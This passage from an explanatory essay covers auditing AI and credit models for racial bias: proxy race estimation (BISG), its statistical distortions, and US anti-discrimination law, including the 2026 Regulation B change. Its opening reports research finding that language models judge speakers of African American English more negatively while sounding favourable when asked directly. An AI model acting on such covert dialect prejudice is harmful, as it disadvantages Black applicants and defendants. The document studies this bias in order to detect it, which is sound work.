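An applicant's writing can also signal race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked what the speakers were like. The newer models chose mostly favourable adjectives when asked directly about Black people, but much more negative ones when given only the dialect. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Training with human feedback made the models' statements about Black people more favourable but did not remove the prejudice against speakers of the dialect.

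The models in that study are now old, but Sun and colleagues found a similar divergence in Llama 3, using ambiguous colour words instead of dialect.

If an auditor changes only the name on an applicant's letter, both versions keep the same dialect, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of dialect. The auditor could instead rewrite the letter in another dialect, but this may also change its tone or clarity. A dialect can suggest a person's region and social class as well as race, so a difference in decisions would be harder to interpret than one found by swapping names.

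### What a name swap leaves unchanged

Swapping names also leaves the applicant's neighbourhood, school and work history as they were. Let $f(x,n)$ be 1 if the model approves an application with name $n$ and other details $x$, and 0 if it does not. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be averages over the real applications from groups A and B, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be names typical of each group. If every applicant has a name typical of their group, the gap in approvals is

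$$\big[E_A f(x,n_A) - E_A f(x,n_B)\big] + \big[E_A f(x,n_B) - E_B f(x,n_B)\big].$$

A name swap on A's applications measures the first bracket. The second bracket is the difference that remains when everyone has the same kind of name. For the earlier example of a lender that rejects everyone in neighbourhood N, the second bracket is 50 percentage points but the first is zero, so the lender would pass a name-swap test.

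Gaebler and colleagues found evidence of the same problem in their real applications. They removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, then compared how often the model gave high ratings to each group. The ratios between groups stayed about the same. A simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the redacted files, perhaps by using past jobs or ways of speaking. They therefore warn that passing a name-swap test offers only "limited assurances".

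The second bracket may also reflect differences in income or experience that a lender or employer can lawfully consider. In the teaching applications, the ratios also depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least a 4. With only 801 applicants, these estimates were imprecise.

The effect of names on a lender's real customers may be smaller than a name-swap test suggests. Bowen and colleagues used only names that more than 80 per cent of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white. Gaebler and colleagues used a statistical model to choose the 20 names that most strongly signalled each combination of race and gender. Many real applicants have more ambiguous names. According to census figures, about 73 per cent of Americans with the surname Smith are white and 22 per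 cent are Black.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

To measure the whole gap, an auditor has to compare a lender's real decisions across groups, but most lenders outside the mortgage market do not record race. Auditors in the United States usually estimate race with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method for health plans that wanted to study disparities but lacked data on their members' race, and tested it on about 1.9 million people.

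The method starts with a census list that gives the racial composition of everyone with a particular surname. It then locates the person's address and calculates what share of each group's national population lives in that area. For a person with surname $s$ in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is proportional to the product of these two figures:

$$P(r \mid s,g) \;\propto\; P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r).$$

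Dividing each group's product by the total for all the groups gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 60 per cent to group B. The applicant lives in a census tract that is home to one in 5,000 members of A (0.0002) and one in 20,000 members of B (0.00005). Multiplying the surname and tract figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0002 = 0.00008 for A and 0.6 × 0.00005 = 0.00003 for B. The probability that the applicant belongs to A is therefore 0.00008/0.00011, or about 73 per cent, up from 40 per cent based on the surname alone.

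This calculation assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another.

In *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), the CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants whose race lenders had recorded. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing members of each group from everyone else.

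| Group | Surname alone | Address alone | Both (BISG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| White | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Two ordinary inputs therefore reveal a great deal about race. A credit model that receives an applicant's postcode and a signed letter has both, and would not need a complicated calculation to combine them. With two groups, the formula for BISG is equivalent to

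$$\log\frac{P(A \mid s,g)}{P(B \mid s,g)} = \log\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)} + \log\frac{P(g \mid A)}{P(g \mid B)}.$$

In the example, the surname contributes −0.41 and the address 1.39, for a total of 0.98, which corresponds to the same 73 per cent. A network could compute the two contributions in separate neurons and add them only in the final score, together with income and debts. An auditor might accurately label the neurons "surname" and "address" without considering what they reveal together.

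### From health plans to car loans

The CFPB used BISG to investigate car loans, where a dealer often arranges the loan and can add a markup to the lender's interest rate. In 2013 it brought a case against Ally Bank, and related cases against other lenders followed until 2016. The Ally case led to payments of $98 million, including an $80 million settlement for borrowers. Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, objected that Ally's loan data did not record race, so the bureau could not know which borrowers belonged to a minority and would probably contact many who did not.

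That is a serious objection to using BISG to decide who should receive compensation, but a weaker one to using it to estimate an average gap, because errors about individuals can cancel out across a large group. Whether they do depends on how the errors relate to the lender's decisions.

Critics also questioned the accuracy of the bureau's estimates. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA), whose members arranged such loans, cited a study in which the bureau's method overestimated the number of African Americans by 41 per cent. In the bureau's own mortgage sample, the probabilities added up to 14,262 Black applicants when the true number was 11,871, an overestimate of 20 per cent. The bureau suggested that this may have happened because the census covers the whole population, and Black people make up a larger share of the population than of mortgage applicants.

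Some auditors turn the probabilities into labels, for instance by counting a person as Black only if the probability is at least 80 per cent. In the bureau's sample, this rule would have identified only 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants, or 39 per cent, even though the AUC was 0.95. It would also have labelled 580 other applicants as Black. The same threshold would have identified only one of the 248 American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

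Auditors can instead assign each person to the most likely group. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) credits Zhang with introducing this approach to fair-lending research. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose race was on record, using a version of BISG that also uses first names. It labelled 65 per cent of Black voters Black and 32 per cent white. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74 per cent were Black.

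The CFPB used the probabilities rather than labels, which it warned could make gaps between groups look smaller. Research on mortgages has often found the opposite. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) compared several methods with recorded race and found that BISG predicted it best. But according to Xin and colleagues, that study and an earlier one showed that analyses based on BISG tend to overestimate racial gaps.

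### Why estimated race distorts a gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains the overestimate with an example in which the auditor knows only where people live. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who uses labels counts everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income one as B.

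An auditor who uses weights will count each person in the high-income neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. If $p_i(u)$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $u$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the lender approves that person and 0 otherwise, the weighted estimate of the group's approval rate is

$$\hat\mu_w(u) = \frac{\sum_i p_i(u)\,Y_i}{\sum_i p_i(u)}.$$

The table shows the results of both methods for three lending rules, two of them from Chen and colleagues. Each gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

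| Lending rule | True gap | Estimate from labels | Estimate from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the high-income area and nobody in the other | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| High-income area: approve 80% of A, 70% of B. Low-income area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| High-income area: approve 70% of A, 80% of B. Low-income area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |

The labels exaggerate the gap in all three cases because they lead the auditor to count a difference between places as a difference between groups. Under the rule that uses only the area, the lender approves the 30 members of B in the high-income neighbourhood, but the auditor counts them as A. The auditor also counts the 30 rejected members of A in the low-income neighbourhood as B.

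For a large sample, the error in a group's approval rate under labels simplifies to

$$\Delta_1 e - \Delta_2 m.$$

Here $e$ is the share of people labelled as members who are not members, and $\Delta_1$ is their approval rate minus that of correctly labelled members. Similarly, $m$ is the share of members who are not labelled, and $\Delta_2$ is their approval rate minus that of labelled members. For Black applicants in the CFPB's sample, the 80 per cent rule gives $e = 0.11$ and $m = 0.61$, so the result is much more sensitive to $\Delta_2$ than to $\Delta_1$. If Black applicants below the threshold mostly live in richer and more racially mixed areas, lenders will probably approve them more often than those above it, and the auditor will underestimate the approval rate of Black applicants.

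With weights, the error in a group's approval rate is

$$-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}_u, Y \mid Z)]}{P(u)},$$

where $Z$ is whatever the auditor uses to estimate race, $\mathbf{1}_u$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and $P(u)$ is the group's share of all applicants. The covariance measures whether members get better or worse decisions than other people with the same $Z$. Under the rule that approves 80 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B in the high-income area, it is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.021 for B in each neighbourhood. B makes up half the applicants, so its estimated approval rate is 4.2 points too high. A's is 4.2 points too low, and the estimated gap is 8.4 points too small.

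Weighting by estimated race has a serious weakness in an audit for discrimination. If a model treats members of one racial group worse than members of another with the same surname and address, weighting will hide part of the difference. Weighting is accurate when people with the same surname and address have the same average outcome whatever their race, as they would if the model considered only surname and address. But real credit models also consider income and debts, which can differ between groups within the same neighbourhood.

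Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications, estimating race only from the racial composition of each applicant's census tract. Labels overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weights underestimated them. Raising the threshold for a label from 50 to 90 per cent increased the overestimate and left 63 per cent of applicants without a label. The lower threshold did better only because two errors happened to offset each other, so it might not do so on another lender's data.

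Estimated race can also make a gap look much too small. Greenwald and Howell (2023) report that errors in BISG reduced the measured racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43 per cent. At that rate, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.7.

Both kinds of distortion can occur together, as they do in the North Carolina data. Xin and colleagues matched each voter with the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. By recorded race, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. If errors in the labels were related to premiums only through race, people labelled Black would average $2.08 above the true white average, because many of them are white. People labelled white would average $0.37 above it, because many of them are Black. The measured gap would then shrink to $1.71.

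The gap measured with the labels was $3.42. The errors also depended on place, because the method is more likely to label people Black if they live in areas with many Black residents. Since premiums vary between areas, this enlarged the gap, and by more than the mixing of groups reduced it. Adjusting for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment brought the two gaps closer together, to $1.74 with recorded race and $2.27 with the labels.

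### Bounds and corrections

One remedy is to report the full range of gaps consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, give a method for calculating this range when the auditor has two separate sources. The lender's records link names and addresses to decisions, and the census links names and addresses to race. Neither links race to decisions, so in general many gaps are consistent with both.

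Suppose an auditor knows the racial composition of the two neighbourhoods and that the lender approved 77 per cent of people in the high-income one and 23 per cent in the low-income one. These are the approval rates under the rule with a true gap of 30 points. In the high-income neighbourhood, the 77 approvals could include as few as 7 of the 30 members of B, or all 30. In the low-income neighbourhood, the 23 approvals could all have gone to A or all to B. The gap could therefore be anything from 86 points in favour of A to 6 points in favour of B. If the neighbourhoods were instead 95 per cent A and 95 per cent B, with the same approval rates, the range would narrow to between 44 and 64 points in favour of A. A wide range may frustrate a regulator, but the data can't support a narrower one without further assumptions.

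McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, obtain a single figure by making a different assumption from the one behind weighting. They assume that among people of the same race in the same place, surnames have no connection with the outcome. Differences between surnames can then reveal differences between races. Suppose that, in one neighbourhood, people with one surname have a 90 per cent probability of belonging to A and the lender approves 68 per cent of them. People with another surname have a 20 per cent probability of belonging to A and the lender approves 54 per cent of them. If $a$ and $b$ are the approval rates of the two groups,

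$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0.68, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.54.$$

The solution is $a = 0.70$ and $b = 0.50$, a gap of 20 points. If the two surnames were equally common, weighting would give a gap of only 10 points.

McCartan and colleagues tested their method, BIRDiE, on North Carolina voter records, where they could compare its estimates with recorded race. For one racial gap, it removed about 80 per cent of the error. They then used it on American tax records, which do not include race, to study who claims the mortgage interest deduction, and found racial differences that unequal rates of home ownership could not fully explain.

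*$\ell$BISG* (2026) says BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible than the one behind weighting, but notes that both methods need accurate probabilities of race. BIRDiE's assumption could fail if a language model responds directly to the applicant's surname. An auditor can check for this by replacing a surname with another typical of the same racial group. If the decisions change, surnames affect them for reasons other than race, and BIRDiE's estimate may be wrong.

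### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. The firm published four reports. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) announced that the firm had found no significant differences in price for any protected group. However, the model had approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants.

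In its third report, in 2022, Relman Colfax identified an alternative model with less disparity that would probably have been workable. Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished the analysis, so the firm recommended that Upstart use the same methods to look for alternatives to its current and future models, instead of adopting that one.

The oversight ended in March 2024. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the firm found no disparities in pricing and no evidence that variables in the model acted as close proxies for protected groups. But the firm again found a gap in approvals for Black applicants.

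These findings are compatible, because many variables that are each only weakly associated with race can together produce a gap, as the 25 spending details did in an earlier example. The gap could also reflect real differences in credit risk. But the alternative model suggests that at least part of the gap in the version tested in 2022 was avoidable, even though the firm had found no single variable responsible for it.

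## What discrimination law asks for as proof

Whether a gap like the one in Upstart's approvals is unlawful in the United States depends on which of two legal theories the plaintiff can use. Under *disparate treatment*, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant treated people differently because of a protected attribute. Under *disparate impact*, the plaintiff must prove that a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group, and the defendant can respond by justifying the practice. If an auditor finds no unit for race in a lender's model, the lender can offer that result as weak evidence in a disparate-treatment case. The result is nearly irrelevant in a disparate-impact case, because the plaintiff does not have to show that the model represents race.

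### Why the lender acted

Massachusetts used to place every military veteran who passed a civil-service exam above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who had lost posts to veterans with lower scores, sued for sex discrimination, and in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled against her. The legislators must have known that the preference would keep most women out of the best jobs, but the Court held that they had a discriminatory purpose only if they chose it at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. The case concerned the Constitution, but courts also use this test under anti-discrimination statutes.

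Two lenders, Alder and Birch, could both reject everyone in neighbourhood N, where most residents belong to group B. At Alder, a manager tells the engineers to include neighbourhood because it will keep B applicants out. At Birch, the engineers include it because it improves their predictions of default, and the manager accepts the harm to B applicants. If both lenders train on the same data, their networks can have identical weights. An auditor will find a unit for neighbourhood in both networks, but no unit for race. Under the test in *Feeney*, only Alder has committed disparate treatment, because it used neighbourhood in order to exclude B applicants.

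The evidence that separates Alder from Birch is outside the network. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed circumstantial evidence that can reveal a discriminatory purpose, including the size of the effect, the events that led up to the decision, departures from the usual procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time. For a credit model, a plaintiff would want to know who proposed a variable and why, whether the lender skipped its normal validation, and what it did when a test showed a gap. Datta and colleagues' formal definition of proxy use would treat the two lenders alike, because it requires association and influence but no intention.

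A unit for race in a lender's model does not by itself show what the lender intended. Training adjusts weights to reduce prediction errors, and this can produce a unit for race that nobody at the lender wanted or knew about. The unit becomes evidence about the lender once a plaintiff connects it to someone's choices, for instance by showing that engineers found it, saw that it lowered B applicants' scores and released the model anyway. Even then, the lender could reply that it kept the model in spite of the effect, and a court would have to decide whether to believe that.

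A lender that gave its model race as an input could not defend itself by citing good intentions. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, and the Supreme Court held that this was open sex discrimination even if the company meant to protect their future children. A plaintiff could argue that a network that infers race from names and postcodes and lowers scores because of it does the same thing as a network that receives race as an input. The lender would answer that nobody adopted such a policy. How far the reasoning in *Johnson Controls* extends to a signal that emerged in training is an open question. A plaintiff making this argument would need evidence from interventions at ordinary strength as well as from a probe.

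As a defence, the null search does little against an accusation like the one against Alder. Suppose there is an even chance, before anyone looks inside the network, that the lender chose neighbourhood as a deliberate stand-in for race. Choosing it requires no race unit, so suppose the search would find one 10 per cent of the time if the accusation is true and 5 per cent if it is false. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50 per cent to

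$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 49\%.$$

The search is more useful to a lender accused of letting its model infer race, because a model that does so might contain something the search could find. The search's value depends on its detection rate, which the lender would have to establish.

### Effects, reasons and alternatives

Duke Power, an electricity company, openly confined Black employees at a plant in North Carolina to the lowest-paid department until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. From then on, new employees needed a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests to enter the better-paid departments. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its Black men. Employees who had joined the better-paid departments earlier, without a diploma or the tests,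 still did the work satisfactorily.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against a company that required a diploma and certain scores on two tests. The Court left standing the lower courts' finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose. But the requirements excluded far more Black people than white people, and the company had not shown that they were related to the jobs. The rule was at least as easy to inspect as any model, and anyone could confirm that race was not one of its inputs.

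Congress wrote the test into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after a Supreme Court decision two years earlier had made such cases harder to win. It has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

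A plaintiff must name a particular practice, but the 1991 Act lets them treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This rule suits neural networks well because the plaintiff can challenge the model as a whole without finding the neuron responsible.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A charity had complained that the state gave too many tax credits to housing developments in mostly Black parts of Dallas and too few to developments in white suburbs. But the Court required "robust causality", which means that a plaintiff has to point to a policy that causes the disparity, so that defendants are not held liable for disparities they did not create.

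The plaintiff has to show that the *practice* causes the gap, whereas a search for race neurons tests whether *race* causes the decision. This is easy to prove in the case of the lender that rejects everyone in N, because the 50-point gap in approvals disappears if the lender drops that rule. B's approval rate is also only 38 per cent of A's, far below the four-fifths threshold that federal employment guidelines have used since 1978 as a rough sign of adverse impact.

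The lender's justification depends on which explanation from the earlier neighbourhood example is correct. If layoffs at the main local employer explain the extra defaults in N, the lender is measuring a real risk. If only group membership explains them, the lender could still claim a business need, since the rule lowers its losses. A plaintiff would reply that N helps only as a clue to group membership, and inspecting the network will not settle that argument.

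Even a justified rule can fail at the last step. Suppose a quarter of the people in N, in each group, work for the failing employer, and everyone else in N has the same 6.4 per cent default rate as people outside it. For the average in N to be 8.9 per cent, the employer's workers must default about 16 per cent of the time. The lender could ask applicants where they work and reject only the ones who work for that employer.

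| Rule | A approved | B approved | Loans made | Default rate on those loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone in N | 80% | 30% | 1,100 | 6.4% |
| Reject the failing employer's workers | 95% | 82.5% | 1,775 | 6.4% |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 2,000 | 7.5% |

Asking about the employer is a *less discriminatory alternative* because it cuts the gap from 50 points to 12.5 and lets the lender make 675 more loans of the same quality. Approving everyone removes the gap but increases losses, so a lender could fairly say that this policy does not serve its needs as well. Real alternatives rarely narrow the gap without some loss to the lender, and how much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller gap is disputed.

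A lender can find such an alternative without examining the network's internals, by training several models, comparing their accuracy and their gaps, and keeping the results. Upstart's monitor could identify its alternative model this way. Interpretability can help the lender decide what to change, although a search that finds no race unit does not. For example, formal phrasing contributed to stereotyping in Shan and Mueller's experiment. If an auditor found that such phrasing in applicants' letters accounted for much of a gap, the lender could retrain the model without the letters and measure any loss of accuracy.

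### Earnest and Workday

In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used an automated model to help decide refinancing applications. Her office alleged that the model used the average default rate among former students of an applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected applicants who did not hold at least a green card and had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up written policies, testing and oversight for its models. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

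A college's default rate works much like neighbourhood N, and an auditor who found the corresponding unit would correctly label it "college default rate". The rate may reflect how well the college prepares students for work, how much money their families have, or both. The attorney general's theory did not depend on a hidden representation of race. The green-card rule was even simpler, since it was an explicit instruction that anyone with access to the lending rules could read.

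Derek Mobley brought both kinds of claim against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. An outsider can describe a pattern of rejections much more easily than the motives of people who built software he has never seen.

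In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, but it did not decide whether the software discriminates. If Workday searched its models and found no unit for age, that would not defeat the claim, because the applicants could still show that the software passes over older people more often. Age law instead lets an employer defend itself by relying on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the employer need not show that it had no less harmful way to reach its goal.

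### The 2026 rule on credit

From 1977, the federal regulation on credit discrimination, Regulation B, included an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. A neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed one group, unless it met a legitimate business need that no less disparate practice could reasonably meet as well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and in force since July 21, removed that test. Under the new official commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics. The bureau's explanation of the change says that neutral policies may still break the law if they are "proxies or pretexts" for discrimination.

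The bureau's main argument is about wording. The employment law in *Griggs* and the Fair Housing Act both describe effects: the first covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the second covers actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" the listed attributes, which the bureau reads as referring to reasons. The bureau points out that the justices in *Smith* found disparate-impact liability in the section of the age law that mentions effects, but not in the neighbouring section, which does not mention them. It adds that the old effects test relied only on congressional reports.

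The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the credit law in 1976. Other opponents told the bureau that in *Inclusive Communities* the Court also allowed claims under the real-estate lending part of the Fair Housing Act, even though that part has no wording about effects. The bureau answers that this part has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the credit law has nothing comparable.

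The bureau has a reasonable case based on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act alone, but its opponents can point to half a century of practice. Appeals court rulings don't strongly support either side. By the bureau's count, two appeals courts have assumed, without deciding, that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and two have accepted such claims with little discussion. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a borrower can still sue under the Act and ask the court to reject the bureau's view.

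### Why claims about a model's internals now carry more weight

Before July, a regulator who found the 50-point gap in the neighbourhood example didn't need a theory of how the network worked to require the lender to justify its rule. Under the amended regulation, the gap is not a violation by itself. The dispute is now over whether neighbourhood functions as a proxy for race and whether somebody intended it to. Evidence from inside the network is relevant to the first question. A lender will want to report that its network contains a unit for neighbourhood and none for race, while a plaintiff will want probes, interventions and the engineers' notes.

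A comment on credit scoring, which the bureau kept except for a reference to the effects test, pushes in the same direction. According to the comment, scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment", and problems are expected to arise when loan officers use discretion alongside the score. The comment also forbids using any protected attribute except age as a variable. That rule was easy to apply to a scorecard with a dozen printed entries. It is much less clear whether a race signal that a network computes internally counts as a variable. If a court decided that it did, a borrower could win a case by finding the signal, and a lender would have a strong incentive to produce a search that found none.

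That makes a weak search more dangerous than it used to be. When gaps in approval rates could lead to liability on their own, a lender that trusted an uninformative null result still had to address them. Now the null result bears on one of the few issues left in dispute, and a court that does not ask about the detection rate may give it far too much weight. Lenders also have an incentive to search superficially, because a thorough search may turn up a race signal they then have to explain, while a superficial one costs little and tends to find nothing.

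The intent must still come from people. The commentary's phrase "designed or applied" could cover a lender that adopted a model innocently but kept it for a bad reason, so the lender's actions after an audit could matter a great deal. But a lender that learns of a harmful signal and keeps the model for its accuracy resembles Birch, and under *Feeney* knowledge alone does not make it liable.

Statistical gaps can still serve as evidence. Trade groups asked the bureau to declare that statistical imbalances can never establish disparate treatment on their own. The bureau declined, saying courts are better placed to judge what a plaintiff must show at the outset. One industry commenter accepted that parts of a disparate-impact claim could help prove disparate treatment. If a lender cannot explain a large gap and uses a variable with no obvious connection to repayment, there is still reason to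 ask how that variable came to be used.

Lenders also asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep using estimated race to check their own decisions for gaps between groups, partly because other laws still make them liable for effects. The bureau did not forbid the practice, but it declined to confirm that it was allowed. It said that the necessary guidance would be too nuanced and detailed for a regulation, and that it has no authority to advise on the other laws. A cautious lawyer may now prefer to search the network, which doesn't require guessing any customer's race, even though comparing outcomes would tell the lender more.

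### The lawsuits and the laws that still cover effects

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first on May 27, 2026, in the federal court in Washington. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists as fellow plaintiffs the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, whose business includes testing lenders' models for disparities. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among their lawyers. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, and predicts that the loser will appeal, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court.

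The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Because the two cases are in different circuits, the courts could issue conflicting rulings. Lenders are subject to the amended regulation until a court sets it aside.

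Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. A repeal would remove the department's detailed version of the test and signal that it does not intend to bring such cases. It could not undo *Inclusive Communities*, which interprets the statute, so NCLC advises borrowers' lawyers to use the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other loans connected with a home. A lender that used one model for car loans and mortgages could therefore be liable under federal law only for its effects on the mortgages.

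Other federal agencies have also retreated. The FDIC removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025 and now looks for discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit law against many lenders that are not banks, followed on August 7, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). Its commissioners voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims in any context, and they agreed to relax obligations from three earlier settlements, all connected with car dealers. The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the credit law.

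The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also criticizes the statistics, calling estimates of race from names and addresses a "dodgy" method and listing the four-fifths comparison among suspect methods. For employment, it cites a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the federal government cannot constitutionally coerce employers into decisions motivated by race. Agencies cannot repeal the 1991 Act, and workers such as Mobley can still sue even if agencies decline to bring cases.

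For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the gap in federal enforcement leaves much to the states. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026 to cover policies with discriminatory effects. A company that lends nationally will often have to test for such effects regardless of the CFPB's position, because a model that complies with Regulation B may still violate the law in a state such as Massachusetts.

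In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association says that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

### Does impact liability push lenders to consider race?

The CFPB makes the same argument. A lender that can be liable for a gap has to measure it, which means considering people's race, and may then change its policies until the gap looks acceptable. The bureau fears that lenders will treat similar applicants differently, which the law forbids, or drop useful policies because they cannot predict the effect on each group. It also worries that the burden will discourage lenders from using AI models that might extend credit to more people. The FTC goes further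 and says that racial balancing is the only reliable protection against a claim.

Opponents of the rule replied that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing this. They also argued that credit differs from university admissions because one applicant's loan does not use up another's place. That is broadly right, though a lender with limited funds must choose among applicants. The test also addresses part of the objection, because a lender may keep a lending rule that produces a large gap if the rule meets a real need and nobody can show a better way to meet it.

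The worry still has some basis. The lender that replaces neighbourhood with employer looks at nobody's race when it decides on a loan, but it may have picked the new rule partly because the gap was smaller. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after learning that no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. In the same opinion, the Court allowed employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. By analogy, a lender takes less legal risk if it compares models before releasing one than if it withdraws approvals afterwards. The analogy is untested for credit models, and some opponents of disparate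 impact would object even to comparing models in this way.

Looking inside the model still requires auditors and engineers to take race into account. An auditor needs applications labelled by race to recognise a race unit, and an engineer who finds and removes a race direction has changed the model with race in mind. Enforcing the surviving ban on deliberate proxies takes the same kind of data, because the enforcer has to establish which variables are proxies for which protected attributes. A legal rule that discouraged lenders from measuring race would make disparate treatment harder to detect too.

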